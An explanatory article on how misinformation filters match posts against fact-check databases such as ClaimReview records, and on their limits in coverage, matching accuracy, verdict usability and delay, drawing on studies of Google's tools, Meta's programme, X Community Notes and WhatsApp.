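# Misinformation filters that rely on fact-checking databases: what they miss and whose verdicts they use

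## How does a filter built on a fact-check database work?

Fact-checking here means a branch of journalism in which a person or organisation examines the evidence for a claim already in circulation and publishes an article with a conclusion. A claim is a statement of fact that evidence could show to be true or false. The article is called a fact-check, and its conclusion is the verdict, which comes from the publisher's own scale and might be "false", "half true" or "missing context". PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain are among the best-known publishers. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a centre at Duke University that tracks them.

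These articles are collected in fact-check databases that software can search. Each entry records a checked claim with its verdict, publisher and date. A filter compares new content with these entries, whether it is a post, an advertisement or a chatbot's draft answer, and flags it only when it matches one. The filter relies entirely on the judgements of the people who wrote the fact-checks and does not investigate claims itself.

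Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues believed their 2020 paper, *That is a Known Lie*, was the first to treat the detection of previously checked claims as a research task of its own. Earlier designs for automated fact-checking had included it as a step between deciding that a claim is worth checking and gathering evidence, but they described it in little detail and did not test it. The task matters because viral claims come back and politicians repeat themselves (Donald Trump had made one claim more than 80 times), so a fact-checker who starts from scratch may spend hours on a question that a colleague has already answered.

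### One post, step by step

The "Unite the Kingdom" rally took place in London on 13 September 2025. Its organiser, Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, better known as Tommy Robinson, claimed that police had put the crowd at three million. The police had estimated 110,000 to 150,000, according to a fact-check by the charity Full Fact, described in its *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025). Suppose someone then posts: "THREE MILLION in London today, even the cops admit it. Not a word on the BBC."

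The software first has to extract a claim. The post contains two, one about the police and one about the BBC, and readers can't understand either without knowing which day "today" was. A language model can rewrite the first as "Police estimated that three million people attended the Unite the Kingdom rally in London on 13 September 2025". Fact-checkers similarly reword claims so that each database entry makes sense on its own. Shaar and colleagues worked with raw debate sentences and tweets, which are messier. One sentence from a 2016 presidential debate, about Trump's support for the intervention in Libya and his business with Muammar Gaddafi, matched two PolitiFact entries.

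A second model turns the extracted claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts should score much lower. With a good model, "even the cops admit three million" and "police estimated three million" get a high similarity score despite the different wording. But Shaar and colleagues found that two standard language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, often gave quite high scores to unrelated claims. A version of BERT trained specifically to compare sentences did better.

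The filter now retrieves as candidates the hundred database entries whose embeddings are nearest to the post's. This takes very little time because it has computed the entries' embeddings in advance. Many systems also run an ordinary word search, because names and figures are useful clues that an embedding can blur. For the London post, the candidates would probably include Full Fact's entry on the police estimate, other claims about the same rally, and some entries about other marches.

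The filter then reranks only the short list, using a more careful comparison. Shaar and colleagues trained a ranking program on word-search and embedding scores that compared each claim with a fact-check's title, claim summary and full text. Among 16,636 PolitiFact entries, the combination ranked a matching fact-check first for 54% of test claims, compared with 49% for word search over the full articles and 36% for embeddings of the claim summaries alone. These results are for 2020 models, but they show why a pipeline uses both methods.

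A ranked list always has a first entry, even when nobody has checked the claim. The filter therefore needs a similarity threshold, and links the post to the top entry only if the score is above, for example, 0.85 (an invented figure, which would mean something different with another model). Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where a post is linked to a fact-check that does not apply to it, but also makes the filter miss more reworded versions of a claim. Shaar and colleagues did not need a threshold because every claim in their tests had an entry in the database, and they had in mind a journalist skimming three to five suggestions during a live interview. Anyone who wants automatic flagging has to add a threshold and take responsibility for its errors.

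If no entry clears the threshold, the filter returns no match, which doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Some designers reflect this in what they show users. For example, GroundTruth OSINT's *Claim Check*, a small public website, marks a claim false only when it matches the site's file of fact-checks. Otherwise, it describes how much news coverage the site found.

Even after a correct match, the filter must determine whether the post asserts the claim, denies it, mocks it or merely reports it. "Three million? The man can't count" would closely match the same entry, but labeling it would be a mistake. Once the post's stance is settled, the filter applies the action that the platform's staff have chosen in advance for the entry's verdict, which may be a label, a demotion (showing the post to fewer people) or a block.

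### What the database holds

Much of the material for such filters exists because fact-checkers agreed on a format called ClaimReview. It is hidden markup that publishers add to a fact-check's web page so that software can read the claim and the verdict. The Duke Reporters' Lab began developing it in 2015 with Google and the fact-checking community.

Google's guide for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, uses the example of an article that rates the claim "The world is flat". Google requires the record to include a short summary of the claim (preferably under 75 characters), the address of the article, and a rating in words, here "False". The example also lists who checked the claim, who made it (the fictitious Square World Society), when it was made, an article in which it appeared, and a numerical rating of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

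An entry like this is enough for a person, but it is less useful to a filter than it looks. Publishers can word the verdict however they like, and one of Google's own sample ratings reads "Mostly true in the specifics, although the overall claim is somewhat misleading", which leaves unclear whether a platform should label the claim, demote it or leave it alone. The numerical rating might help, but publishers may omit it and their scales differ. The summary also gives only one wording of a claim that people will phrase in many ways. A filter can find the right entry more often if it also reads the full article, though it then has to fetch and store it. In the PolitiFact test, word search ranked the right entry first for 49% of claims when it searched full articles and for 38% when it searched only the summaries.

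Google built two ways to search this material. One is Fact Check Explorer, a search page for fact-checks that Google describes as a tool for fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. The other is an API, which lets other programs query the same results. A developer can send it a text and restrict the results by language, publisher or age. According to Google's *REST Resource* page, the API returns each matching claim with the fact-check's publisher, title, date, web address and verdict in words. It does not return the numerical rating, so the developer of an automatic filter has to interpret the worded verdicts. The developer also has to judge how well each result fits the query.

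Most people, though, saw ClaimReview in ordinary Google searches, where a result from a fact-checker carried a small box with the claim and the verdict. In 2019 Google reported that these boxes appeared more than 11 million times a day, drawn from just over 40,000 fact-checks. By July 2025 more than 250,000 fact-checks had been tagged, according to Poynter (2025). Poynter is the journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredits fact-checkers against a code of principles.

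On 12 June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would phase out the displays, along with six other kinds of special search result. It said the seven were not commonly used and no longer added significant value, and it promised that pages' ranking would not change. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) reports that fact-checkers had no warning, and that people in the European Union had seen the displays over 120 million times in six months of 2024. A Google spokesperson called the removal a minor cleanup that affected very few results. Both descriptions can be true, because 120 million views in six months is about 660,000 a day across 27 countries, which is a very large audience for fact-checkers but a negligible one for a search engine.

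Google's ordinary search result for Full Fact's article on the London rally shows what readers lost. It quoted a passage from deep in the page, which made the march seem to be about the Iraq war and to have drawn over a million people. In a small survey of its own recent fact-checks, Full Fact found that 10–15% of searches showed text suggesting the opposite of its conclusion. It gave no comparable figure for the time before June 2025, so it is unclear how much of this the removal caused.

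The database survived. Google said it would keep maintaining Fact Check Explorer, according to a report by the publication Indicator, reproduced in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. In August 2026 Google's *Fact Check Tools API* page still offered the claim search to developers. The Duke Reporters' Lab also distributes a free dataset of more than 240,000 checked claims, so a filter does not have to depend on Google. The longer-term worry is that publishers will tag fewer fact-checks, because they did the work for free and the box in the search results was their most visible reward. Bill Adair, who directs the Lab, has urged them to keep tagging, partly so that AI search tools can use the records.

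### How Meta applied verdicts

Search engines show fact-checks to people who are already looking something up. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went further and let verdicts change what people saw. It started its fact-checking programme in 2016. After an announcement in January 2025, it replaced the programme in the United States with notes written by users, but continued it elsewhere. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers through the end of 2026, often for much less money.

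According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software first picks out posts that are likely to be false, using signals such as users' reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in people's feeds until someone reviews them. Fact-checkers, who must hold certification from the IFCN or its European counterpart, choose what to review and give it one of six ratings. Posts rated "False" or "Altered" get a notice and the largest cut in distribution, "Partly False" posts get a notice and a smaller cut, and "Missing Context" posts get a notice but no cut in feeds. Meta also stops recommending posts with any of these four ratings and rejects them as ads. Posts rated "Satire" or "True" get neither a label nor a demotion.

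Meta does not delete a post just because a fact-checker rated it, but it penalizes accounts that repeatedly share content rated "False" or "Altered". According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, all their posts appear lower in feeds for 90 days, and pages, groups and websites cannot advertise or earn money during that time.

Meta's software looks for copies of a reviewed post so that one review can cover many posts. It extends the notice, and any demotion, to content that is the same or almost exactly the same. It generally does not extend the notice to a post that makes a similar claim in other words, for the good reason that a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true. For example, "Police estimated three million" is false, while "Robinson said police estimated three million" is true. Meta has set the pipeline's threshold so high that the filter recognises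 copies and mostly leaves paraphrases alone.

Copies alone can account for a large amount of content. Meta reported to the EU that in the second half of 2024, over 150,000 fact-checking articles led to labels and reduced distribution for more than 27 million pieces of content on Facebook in the Union, or roughly 180 per article. It also reported that, on average, 47% of Facebook users who started to share such content stopped after seeing the warning. The fraction of false content on Facebook that the programme reached is unknown, because nobody has counted the false content it missed.

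### Suggesting a fact-check and acting on one

A product can use the same search either to offer possible matches to a person, who decides, or to act on a match automatically.

Journalists mostly use the first kind. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Mastering automated fact-checking*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, teaches them to query Google's API at the start of an investigation, then open the linked article and confirm the rating before relying on it. Tiplines on WhatsApp are somewhere in between. A user forwards a suspicious message to a fact-checker's number, and software looks for an existing fact-check to send back. A person sometimes approves the reply first, but even without that check, a poor answer reaches only the user who asked for it.

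Matching software can also attach a fact-check to an article that never made the claim. By the winter of 2017–18, Google was showing, beside search results for a news outlet, a list of "Reviewed Claims" that its software had matched to the outlet's articles. The software wrongly matched a Washington Post fact-check to an article about Robert Mueller's investigation team in The Daily Caller, a conservative news site. Poynter (2018) reported that Google suspended the feature that January and admitted that it could not deliver the quality it wanted. The bad match amounted to an accusation because it appeared on a public page about the publisher, whereas a reporter who saw it in a list of suggestions would have skipped it in a few seconds.

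### How much can such a filter catch?

A false post has to clear several hurdles before a filter flags it, and the shares multiply:

share of false content flagged = coverage at the time of viewing × match recall × share of matches with a usable verdict

Coverage is the share of false claims in circulation that have an entry in the database, with each claim counted as many times as people post it. An entry added after someone has seen a post does not count for that viewing. Match recall is the share of content repeating a checked claim that the filter links to the right entry. A usable verdict is correct and clear enough to trigger the platform's action. Match recall applies only to claims that have entries, and verdict usability applies only to content linked to the right entry.

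In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false posts, the database covers 300 (coverage of 0.30), the filter matches 240 of those to the right entry (match recall of 0.80), and 228 of those matches have usable verdicts (0.95). The filter flags those 228 posts and lets the other 772 through.

| Change (all numbers invented) | Calculation | Posts flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 228 |
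| Perfect matching | 0.30 × 1.00 × 0.95 | 285 |
| Doubled coverage | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 456 |

A ten per cent improvement in any factor raises the result by ten per cent, but some factors have more room to improve. Match recall of 0.80 can grow by a quarter at most, whereas coverage of 0.30 could more than triple. With these numbers, even perfect matching software would miss over 700 posts. The comparison somewhat overstates the potential gain from coverage, because it assumes that new entries would concern claims as widespread and as easy to match as the old ones. Fact-checkers who already pick the most viral claims would have to write far more than twice as many articles to cover twice as many posts.

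High coverage alone doesn't ensure that platforms act on misinformation. The campaign group Avaaz examined 108 pieces of content about a 2022 anti-vaccine film, selecting only content that fact-checkers had already covered. Six large platforms had labelled or removed only 22% of them, according to Arab News' *Big Tech not doing enough to remove fake news*. Some of that gap is probably due to policy, since a platform can find a match and choose to do nothing, whereas the formula assumes that it acts.

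The formula also leaves out the posts that the filter flags by mistake. Suppose the 1,000 false posts sit among 99,000 others, and the filter wrongly matches 0.5% of those (again an invented rate). It then makes 495 mistaken flags alongside its 228 correct ones. A looser threshold would raise both match recall and the number of mistakes, which makes Meta's restriction to near-identical copies easier to understand. Adding fact-checks to the database doesn't require a looser threshold, but each new entry is another one that posts can wrongly match.

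## How many false claims has anyone fact-checked?

The calculation above used an invented coverage of 0.30 because nobody has measured the real figure. Fact-checkers publish their work and tag much of it, so it is possible to count roughly how many claims they have checked, but nobody counts the denominator, which is all the false claims in circulation.

A researcher could in principle estimate coverage by drawing a random sample of posts, extracting every claim, investigating each one and then looking up the false ones in the database. The investigation takes the most work, because it means fact-checking thousands of mostly dull claims that no fact-checker had thought worth the time. The sample would also leave out private messages, and public posts can disappear. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X whose truth users had questioned in January and February 2026. By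 August, 11.5% of the posts had disappeared from public view.

It has recently become easier to observe which claims people doubt than which claims are false. According to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), large platforms gave people no way to ask for a fact-check until X let users request a note on a post. Many people now ask a chatbot instead. Wack and Warren cite Renault and colleagues, who counted 1,555,275 English-language requests for checks to two AI assistants, Perplexity and X's Grok, between February and September 2025, or about 6,400 a day.

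The number of doubted posts is a poor estimate of the number of false ones. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but the two numbers would be close only if it had made a great many, nearly all of them calling false posts true.

The same sample does show why it matters to weight coverage by circulation. X has a system called Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the questioned posts, but those posts had collected 33.6% of the likes, so coverage looks about twice as large when posts are weighted by likes. Professional fact-checkers also favour widely shared claims, so their coverage is probably better per view than per claim, though nobody knows by how much.

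### What fact-checkers can produce

Ryan counted 437 fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, working in 116 countries and 70 languages. There were about 180 at the end of 2016, but the growth has stopped. Ten projects started in 2025, and more than 30 stopped posting. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. The number of projects is a weak guide to how much fact-checking goes on, because losing that column lowers the count by no more than the closure of a one-person website.

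Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had checked between January 2019 and April 2024, using the Duke Reporters' Lab's ClaimReview database. That is about 110 claims a day worldwide, or 14 a month for each organisation. To build a test for automated fact-checking systems, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, merged records from Google, the open-data project Data Commons and publishers' own pages. This gave them about 398,000 records from January 2016 to March 2026, again a little over 100 a day.

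Both figures exclude fact-checks that publishers never tagged, and the 6,400 daily requests to chatbots include many repeats and many about accurate posts. Even so, the requests in one language outnumber the world's tagged fact-checks by more than fifty to one.

Fact-checkers lack the resources to close a gap of that size. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on survey answers from 141 accredited organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Income fell for nearly half of them during the year, while 38.3% cut staff and 23.4% added staff. The share of organisations that checked at least some claims on a topic fell from the previous year for every topic on the network's list. The table gives these shares for the topics where the network reported both years.

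| Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Elections and political claims | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Media reporting | 67.9% | 51.8% |
| Technology | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| Historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

These figures measure how many teams covered a topic, so a team that published one climate fact-check counts the same as one that published fifty. The International Fact-Checking Network says it is unclear whether teams were doing less of everything or narrowing their scope on purpose. Either way, a filter now has fewer organisations to rely on for climate claims.

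The kind of claim being checked is changing too. The share of organisations that focus mostly on non-political falsehoods online fell from 31.4% to 24.1%, while the share that focus mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%. This shift probably makes fact-checks less useful to social platforms. Matching systems work well on claims that people copy and repost, such as a viral hoax about a miracle cure, but a minister's misuse of a statistic may never appear in a post.

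### How fact-checkers choose claims

With so little capacity, a fact-checker has to turn down nearly everything. Full Fact explained its choices in a study with the University of Westminster, which Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) published as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*. The charity monitors news media, politics and social media, partly with software that picks out checkable statements, and favours claims that

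- bear on a current debate of public interest, typically when major politicians or media outlets make them;
- could do harm to people's lives;
- have spread widely or could reach many people, where a quick rebuttal would serve the public;
- make good teaching examples of a kind of misinformation or of a tactic behind it;
- come from Facebook or Instagram users who flagged them as possible misinformation, if they qualify for Meta's fact-checking programme.

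Fact-checkers are unlikely to check a false rumour about parking charges in a small town, seen by 300 people, under any of these criteria. Skipping it is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means that a filter relying on their verdicts will miss most false claims that reach so few people, however good its software becomes.

Full Fact also acknowledges that fact-checkers don't publish everything they investigate. They often drop a claim after some initial research if the evidence is inconclusive or if they find no misinformation. So when a filter finds no entry for a claim, the claim may be unchecked, checked without a conclusion, or checked and found to be fine, and the database doesn't record which.

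Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that fact-checkers do not check a random sample of claims, so researchers can't generalise freely from fact-checks to the claims in circulation. Fact-checks therefore can't replace the missing count of all false claims. If 17% of a database's entries concern health, for example, it doesn't follow that 17% of false claims do.

Low coverage would matter less if fact-checkers reliably picked the claims that do damage, and the same study offers mixed evidence on whether they do. It covers 112 Full Fact articles, published between January 2025 and March 2026, about content that AI had or might have produced. Using a model of how false information leads to harm, the researchers found that 46 items could plausibly contribute to a specific and substantial harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential,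 in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim for it to matter and in 19 because the topic was trivial. The researchers made these judgements afterwards, with information about audiences that a fact-checker may not have when a claim first appears, and an unimportant fake can still be a good teaching example. But the results suggest that fact-checkers' choices only loosely match the potential for harm, so a platform can't assume that claims missing from the database are harmless.

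### Which claims the database holds

Guo and colleagues sorted the verdicts in their 214,646 records into three groups. "False", which included "misleading" and "mostly false", made up 76.3%. Another 19.4% were unclear, with verdicts such as "half true", "mixture" and "missing context", and 4.3% were true or mostly true. Rothermel and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a claim had to be true, with any picture or video in its proper context and nothing important left out. Only about 0.3% of records yielded a claim that met this standard. A database filter therefore has almost no verdicts it can use to confirm that a post is accurate.

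The 19.4% raises a different problem, because the worked example assumed that 95% of correct matches come with a usable verdict. That share will be lower if a platform acts only on a plain "false" and its matches resemble the database as a whole. Meta partly avoids this problem by giving "Missing Context" its own rating and notice.

English accounts for 31.6% of the records, Arabic for 13.7%, Spanish for 10.6%, Hindi for 7.5% and Portuguese for 6.3%. Italian, Turkish, German and Polish follow, with between 4.3% and 2.7% each. The other 42 languages share 17.2%, an average of fewer than 900 claims each over more than five years. Mandarin, which has more native speakers than any other language, is either among those 42 or absent. Hindi has many times as many speakers as Italian but less than twice as many entries. The database covers 51 languages, while Ryan counted 70 in which fact-checkers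 work. The two counts come from different years, but some fact-checkers' work seems never to reach the database.

Fact-checking is also spread unevenly across countries. There is at least one project in 116 countries and none in roughly 80. The United States had 61 projects at the end of 2025, India has about two dozen for a population four times as large, and Australia has four. More than 80 projects work in countries that Reporters Without Borders considers particularly dangerous for journalism, where coverage can depend on very few people. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after threats over her reporting on the 1982 bombing of Brazzaville's airport. A filter can sometimes use a fact-check from abroad for a rumour that crosses borders, but is unlikely to find one for a rumour about a provincial governor.

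Politics and government make up nearly 30% of Guo and colleagues' records, health 17.3%, and international relations and conflicts 12.6%. Crime, religion, disasters and the environment, science and technology, and social and economic issues together account for about a third, and the rest fit no category. The mix changes with the news. Health claims surged in the COVID-19 years, and political claims peaked near big elections, so a filter will have the most fact-checks on topics that were recently big news. The records don't show whether science has a small share because few false claims about it circulate or because few fact-checkers cover it, since they don't count false claims that went unchecked.

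Another way to estimate coverage is to count fact-checks of sites that are likely to publish false claims. *CRED-1* (2026) is a dataset of 2,672 websites from two public lists of low-credibility sources, with the number of fact-checks in Google's index for each site. Only 67 of the sites (2.5%) had any, and those 67 had 332 between them. These figures probably understate coverage. A fact-checker may have examined a claim from one of these sites without naming the site in the record, and Rothermel and colleagues found that only 13.3% of ClaimReview records give an address where the claim appeared. Some of the sites may also repeat claims that fact-checkers examined when they appeared elsewhere. Still, for coverage to be good, fact-checkers would need to have examined claims from many of the other sites without naming them.

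### The growing share of AI fakes

Full Fact published its first fact-check of AI-generated content in early 2023. Content that AI produced, or may have produced, accounted for 24% of its fact-checks in the fifteen months to March 2026. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the figure was 8% in a study a year earlier. The most common political fakes were videos of prominent figures announcing policies that did not exist.

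The headline figure in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter (24%) of what the charity checks, leaves out uncertainty about whether AI was involved. Of the 112 articles in the study, 33 stated that it was, 13 called it almost certain or used words to that effect, and 66 were less sure or did not assess the question. The tripled share of Full Fact's output also does not mean that the share in circulation has tripled, since Full Fact chooses what to check and may have become more interested in AI-generated content.

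Coverage is a worry mostly because new false claims now take so little effort to make. Someone can invent a policy announcement, complete with footage, in minutes, and the database will have no entry for it. Fact-checkers can't work that fast. In 68 of the 112 cases, the evidence included visible or audible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, but glitches are becoming rarer as the tools improve. Some AI companies put invisible watermarks in their output, which help identify fake pictures and video. With audio alone, experts often can't reach a firm conclusion, and the voice may belong to a skilled impersonator.

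Since fact-checkers tend to drop inconclusive cases, fake audio is probably under-represented in the database even compared with other AI fakes. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work, and another 42.3% called them a moderate one. If staff numbers stay the same, time spent checking AI fakes will most likely be taken from more ordinary claims.

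### Searching for claims that someone had already checked

A filter can only use a fact-check it can find, and most developers have to search through Google. Yang, Christensen and colleagues at the University of Florida tested how well this worked in December 2022. For *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024), they took 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 at random from FakeCovid, a dataset of more than 5,000 fact-checks from Poynter and Snopes. They sent each claim to Google's API and recorded the results.

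Of the 1,000 claims, 842 had no results, 101 had one, and 57 had between two and ten.

The 15.8% measures what the index held and what the search could find in it. It does not measure the share of misinformation that fact-checkers cover, because every claim in the test came from a collection of fact-checks. In a sense this is worse news for a filter than low coverage would be, since a filter that relied on this search could have flagged at most 158 of the 1,000 claims even though journalists had checked them all.

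Yang and colleagues suspect that the missing fact-checks were online but lacked the optional ClaimReview markup. That is plausible, but FakeCovid draws on fact-checks in many languages, and an English query may not find one recorded in Hindi or Spanish. The search may also have missed fact-checks that worded the claim differently. The test can't distinguish these causes, which need different fixes: more tagging, translation or better matching.

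The wording of a claim affected which results came back. The researchers found 21 topics on which two or more of their claims made the same point in different words, and compared the results for each pair. They divided the number of results the two claims shared by the total number of different results, so 1 means identical results and 0 means no overlap. The figure was 0.5 or less for 17 of the 21 topics, including eight where it was 0. For example, two claims linking the virus to 5G mobile networks returned four fact-checks between them, with none in common. Some of the reworded claims also differed in detail, which might justify different results, but the distinction would hardly matter to a user worried about 5G masts.

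Most of the results that did come back were relevant. Three members of the team judged whether each result dealt with the same issue as the claim, and by majority vote 273 of the 289 results in English did. They were unanimous on about 91% of the results, though their agreement beyond chance was only modest. Among the 272 relevant results with a verdict in English, the verdict was false for 217, partly false for 32 and unratable for 22.

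The one remaining result had the verdict "True". The claim was that people should wear a surgical mask with the coloured side out if they are sick and the white side out if they are not. Google returned a fact-check of a different, correct claim, that the coloured side should always face out. Two of the three judges had accepted the match, but the researchers later described it as a mistake. An automatic filter would have labelled the false health advice "True".

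Yang and colleagues also noticed that the API and Google's own search page could give slightly different results. Their test is now four years old and covered one topic. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the same claims, so it is hard to know whether the search has improved.

The closest thing to a newer audit is a Brazilian master's dissertation, *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (Gomes, 2025), which used three collections of Portuguese texts. When a first web search found no close match for a text, as happened for 71% to 94% of texts depending on the collection, a language model extracted the central claim. Gomes also searched for fact-checks through Google's API, which returned at least one for 58.8% of the items in a tweet collection built from existing fact-checks, 4.8% of WhatsApp messages from the pandemic, and 0.7% of news items mostly from 2016 to 2018.

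The 58.8% is best compared with the Florida 15.8%, since both start from claims that somebody had checked. The gap may reflect a better index, the cleaned-up queries or just different tagging habits in another country. Neither of the low figures measures coverage of false claims, because all three collections mix true items with false ones and fact-checkers seldom publish on true claims. More than half of the WhatsApp messages were true. The news items also date from the first years of ClaimReview, when few publishers used it.

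Even so, the spread gives buyers and builders of these filters reason to be wary of test results. Developers like to test on claims taken from fact-checks, because those claims are already labelled. A filter can do well on such a test and then match only one in twenty of the messages people actually forward to each other.

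## How soon does a fact-check arrive, and how long does it stay right?

For hours or days after a false claim appears, the database holds nothing about it. Any live filter faces this problem, but the Florida test left it out. Fact-checkers choose claims partly because they have spread widely, so much of the spread may be over before checking starts. Checking one nontrivial claim by hand then takes from a day or two to a week or two (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021, *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims*).

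### The race between posts and fact-checks

The same researchers write that half the spread of some very viral false claims happens within ten minutes. The paper they cite, *A Bayesian approach for predicting the popularity of tweets* (Zaman, Fox and Bradlow, 2013), is about forecasting retweets from the first few minutes of activity. It covers tweets in general, so the figure is not good evidence about false claims.

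There is firmer evidence on how quickly an ordinary post stops getting views. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan tracked about 5,000 tweets for eleven hours in January 2023, just after Twitter began publishing view counts, and checked them again after 24 hours. The median tweet got half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. In a larger sample, about two-thirds of tweets gained 10% or less between the first day and the third. Most of these tweets had tiny audiences, and a viral falsehood probably keeps getting views for longer. Other people also repeat a claim after the original post has faded. A fact-check published on the fourth day does almost nothing about the first tweet, but a filter can still use it on the next day's copies.

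The delay therefore has to be compared with how long the claim circulates. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to measure the delay in *Hoaxy*, which describes a system for tracking misinformation on Twitter. Over roughly three months from October 2015, they collected about 1.29 million tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. They then shifted one series of tweet counts in time against the other to find the offset at which the rises and falls lined up best. Sharing of fact-checks trailed sharing of fake news by about 13 hours, and they give the typical range as 10 to 20 hours.

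This is a lag between two streams of links, so it doesn't measure how long any particular claim went unchecked. Even a tweet linking to a year-old Snopes article counted as fact-checking activity. The researchers also smoothed the data over 24 hours and did not rule out longer lags, such as a week.

In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) measured how long fact-checks of individual rumours took to appear. They used 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections, which academic monitors had recorded on Twitter whether or not anyone had checked them. They searched Google for fact-checks and found at least one for 63 of the rumours. The median first fact-check came out four days after the rumour appeared and three days after it peaked, by which time 79% of the posts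 had already appeared. For 32% of the checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week.

The four-day figure is a better guide for a filter than the 13-hour one because it measures when a database entry could first have existed. However, it comes from one election on one platform, and the data stop on 1 December 2022. If a rumour came back in 2024, the later posts are missing and the 79% figure is too high. On the other hand, the United States has more fact-checkers than any other country, so the wait may well be longer elsewhere.

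The study also offers a rare estimate of coverage, though only for prominent rumours in one campaign. Fact-checkers covered 47% of the rumours, and those rumours accounted for 52% of the posts. If 21% of those posts came after the fact-check, then only about 11% of all the posts appeared when a filter could have had an entry to match. This figure is rough because the 21% may not be weighted by the size of each rumour.

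No comparable measurement of professional fact-checkers seems to have appeared since. The newer figures are for volunteers on X, who are faster but still take hours. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that health-related Community Notes that received a verdict from other users were submitted a median of six to seven hours after the post, and took about as long again to get that verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives medians of 10.4 and 7.2 hours for the same two stages. At either speed, a typical tweet has had most of its views before readers see the note.

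### What the delay costs

Suppose a false claim gets 100,000 views, half of them before a fact-check comes out. Even a perfect filter can act on only the other 50,000. With the match recall of 0.80 and the usable-verdict share of 0.95 from the earlier example, the filter acts on 38,000.

That applies only to claims that someone eventually checks. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that such claims account for only 30% of views of false content.

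| Views before the fact-check | Most a filter could reach, for a checked claim | Reached with imperfect matching and verdicts | Reached across all false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 11.4% |
| 79% (if views followed the midterm posts) | 21% | 16% | 4.8% |

In the middle row, perfect matching would raise the last figure from 11.4% to about 14%. Publishing early enough that only a quarter of views came before the fact-check would raise it to about 17%. But fact-checkers can't simply work faster. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that the evidence is often not online, so a fact-checker has to contact experts or witnesses, and then the article goes through cross-checks and editing.

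A platform can act sooner by demoting suspicious posts before fact-checkers reach a verdict, as Meta does. But some accurate posts then also lose readers during the hours when people most want to read them.

### Old falsehoods come back

For these reasons, a database filter is often nearly useless against new rumours. The best argument for building one is that a lot of misinformation is old.

Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, collected images from public WhatsApp groups about politics, more than 400 in Brazil around its 2018 election and 4,200 in India around its 2019 election. They searched these images for pictures that fact-checkers had found to be misinformation, using perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that change little when someone crops a picture or adds a bit of text. Then they compared the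 date of each share with the date of the first fact-check.

| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation images found | 135 | 205 |
| Total shares | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares after the first fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |
| Most shares of a single image after its fact-check | 96 | 1,089 |

One picture accounts for more than a third of the Indian shares. Without it, the Indian figure falls to 71.7%, which is still very high.

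WhatsApp could not have flagged these images on its servers, because it encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Reis and colleagues proposed storing a list of fingerprints of debunked images on each phone. The app would check a picture against the list before encrypting it and again after decrypting it on the recipient's phone, and could then show a warning or block forwarding. The list would need frequent updates to avoid adding a further delay after each fact-check.

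The percentages are the most such a system could have flagged among these images, and it would have prevented fewer shares if some people ignored the warnings. They also exclude misinformation that nobody checked, since the researchers started from images with fact-checks. This starting point explains much of the gap between India, where 82% of shares came after the fact-check, and the US midterms, where 21% of posts did, because the American researchers started from rumours about an election then under way.

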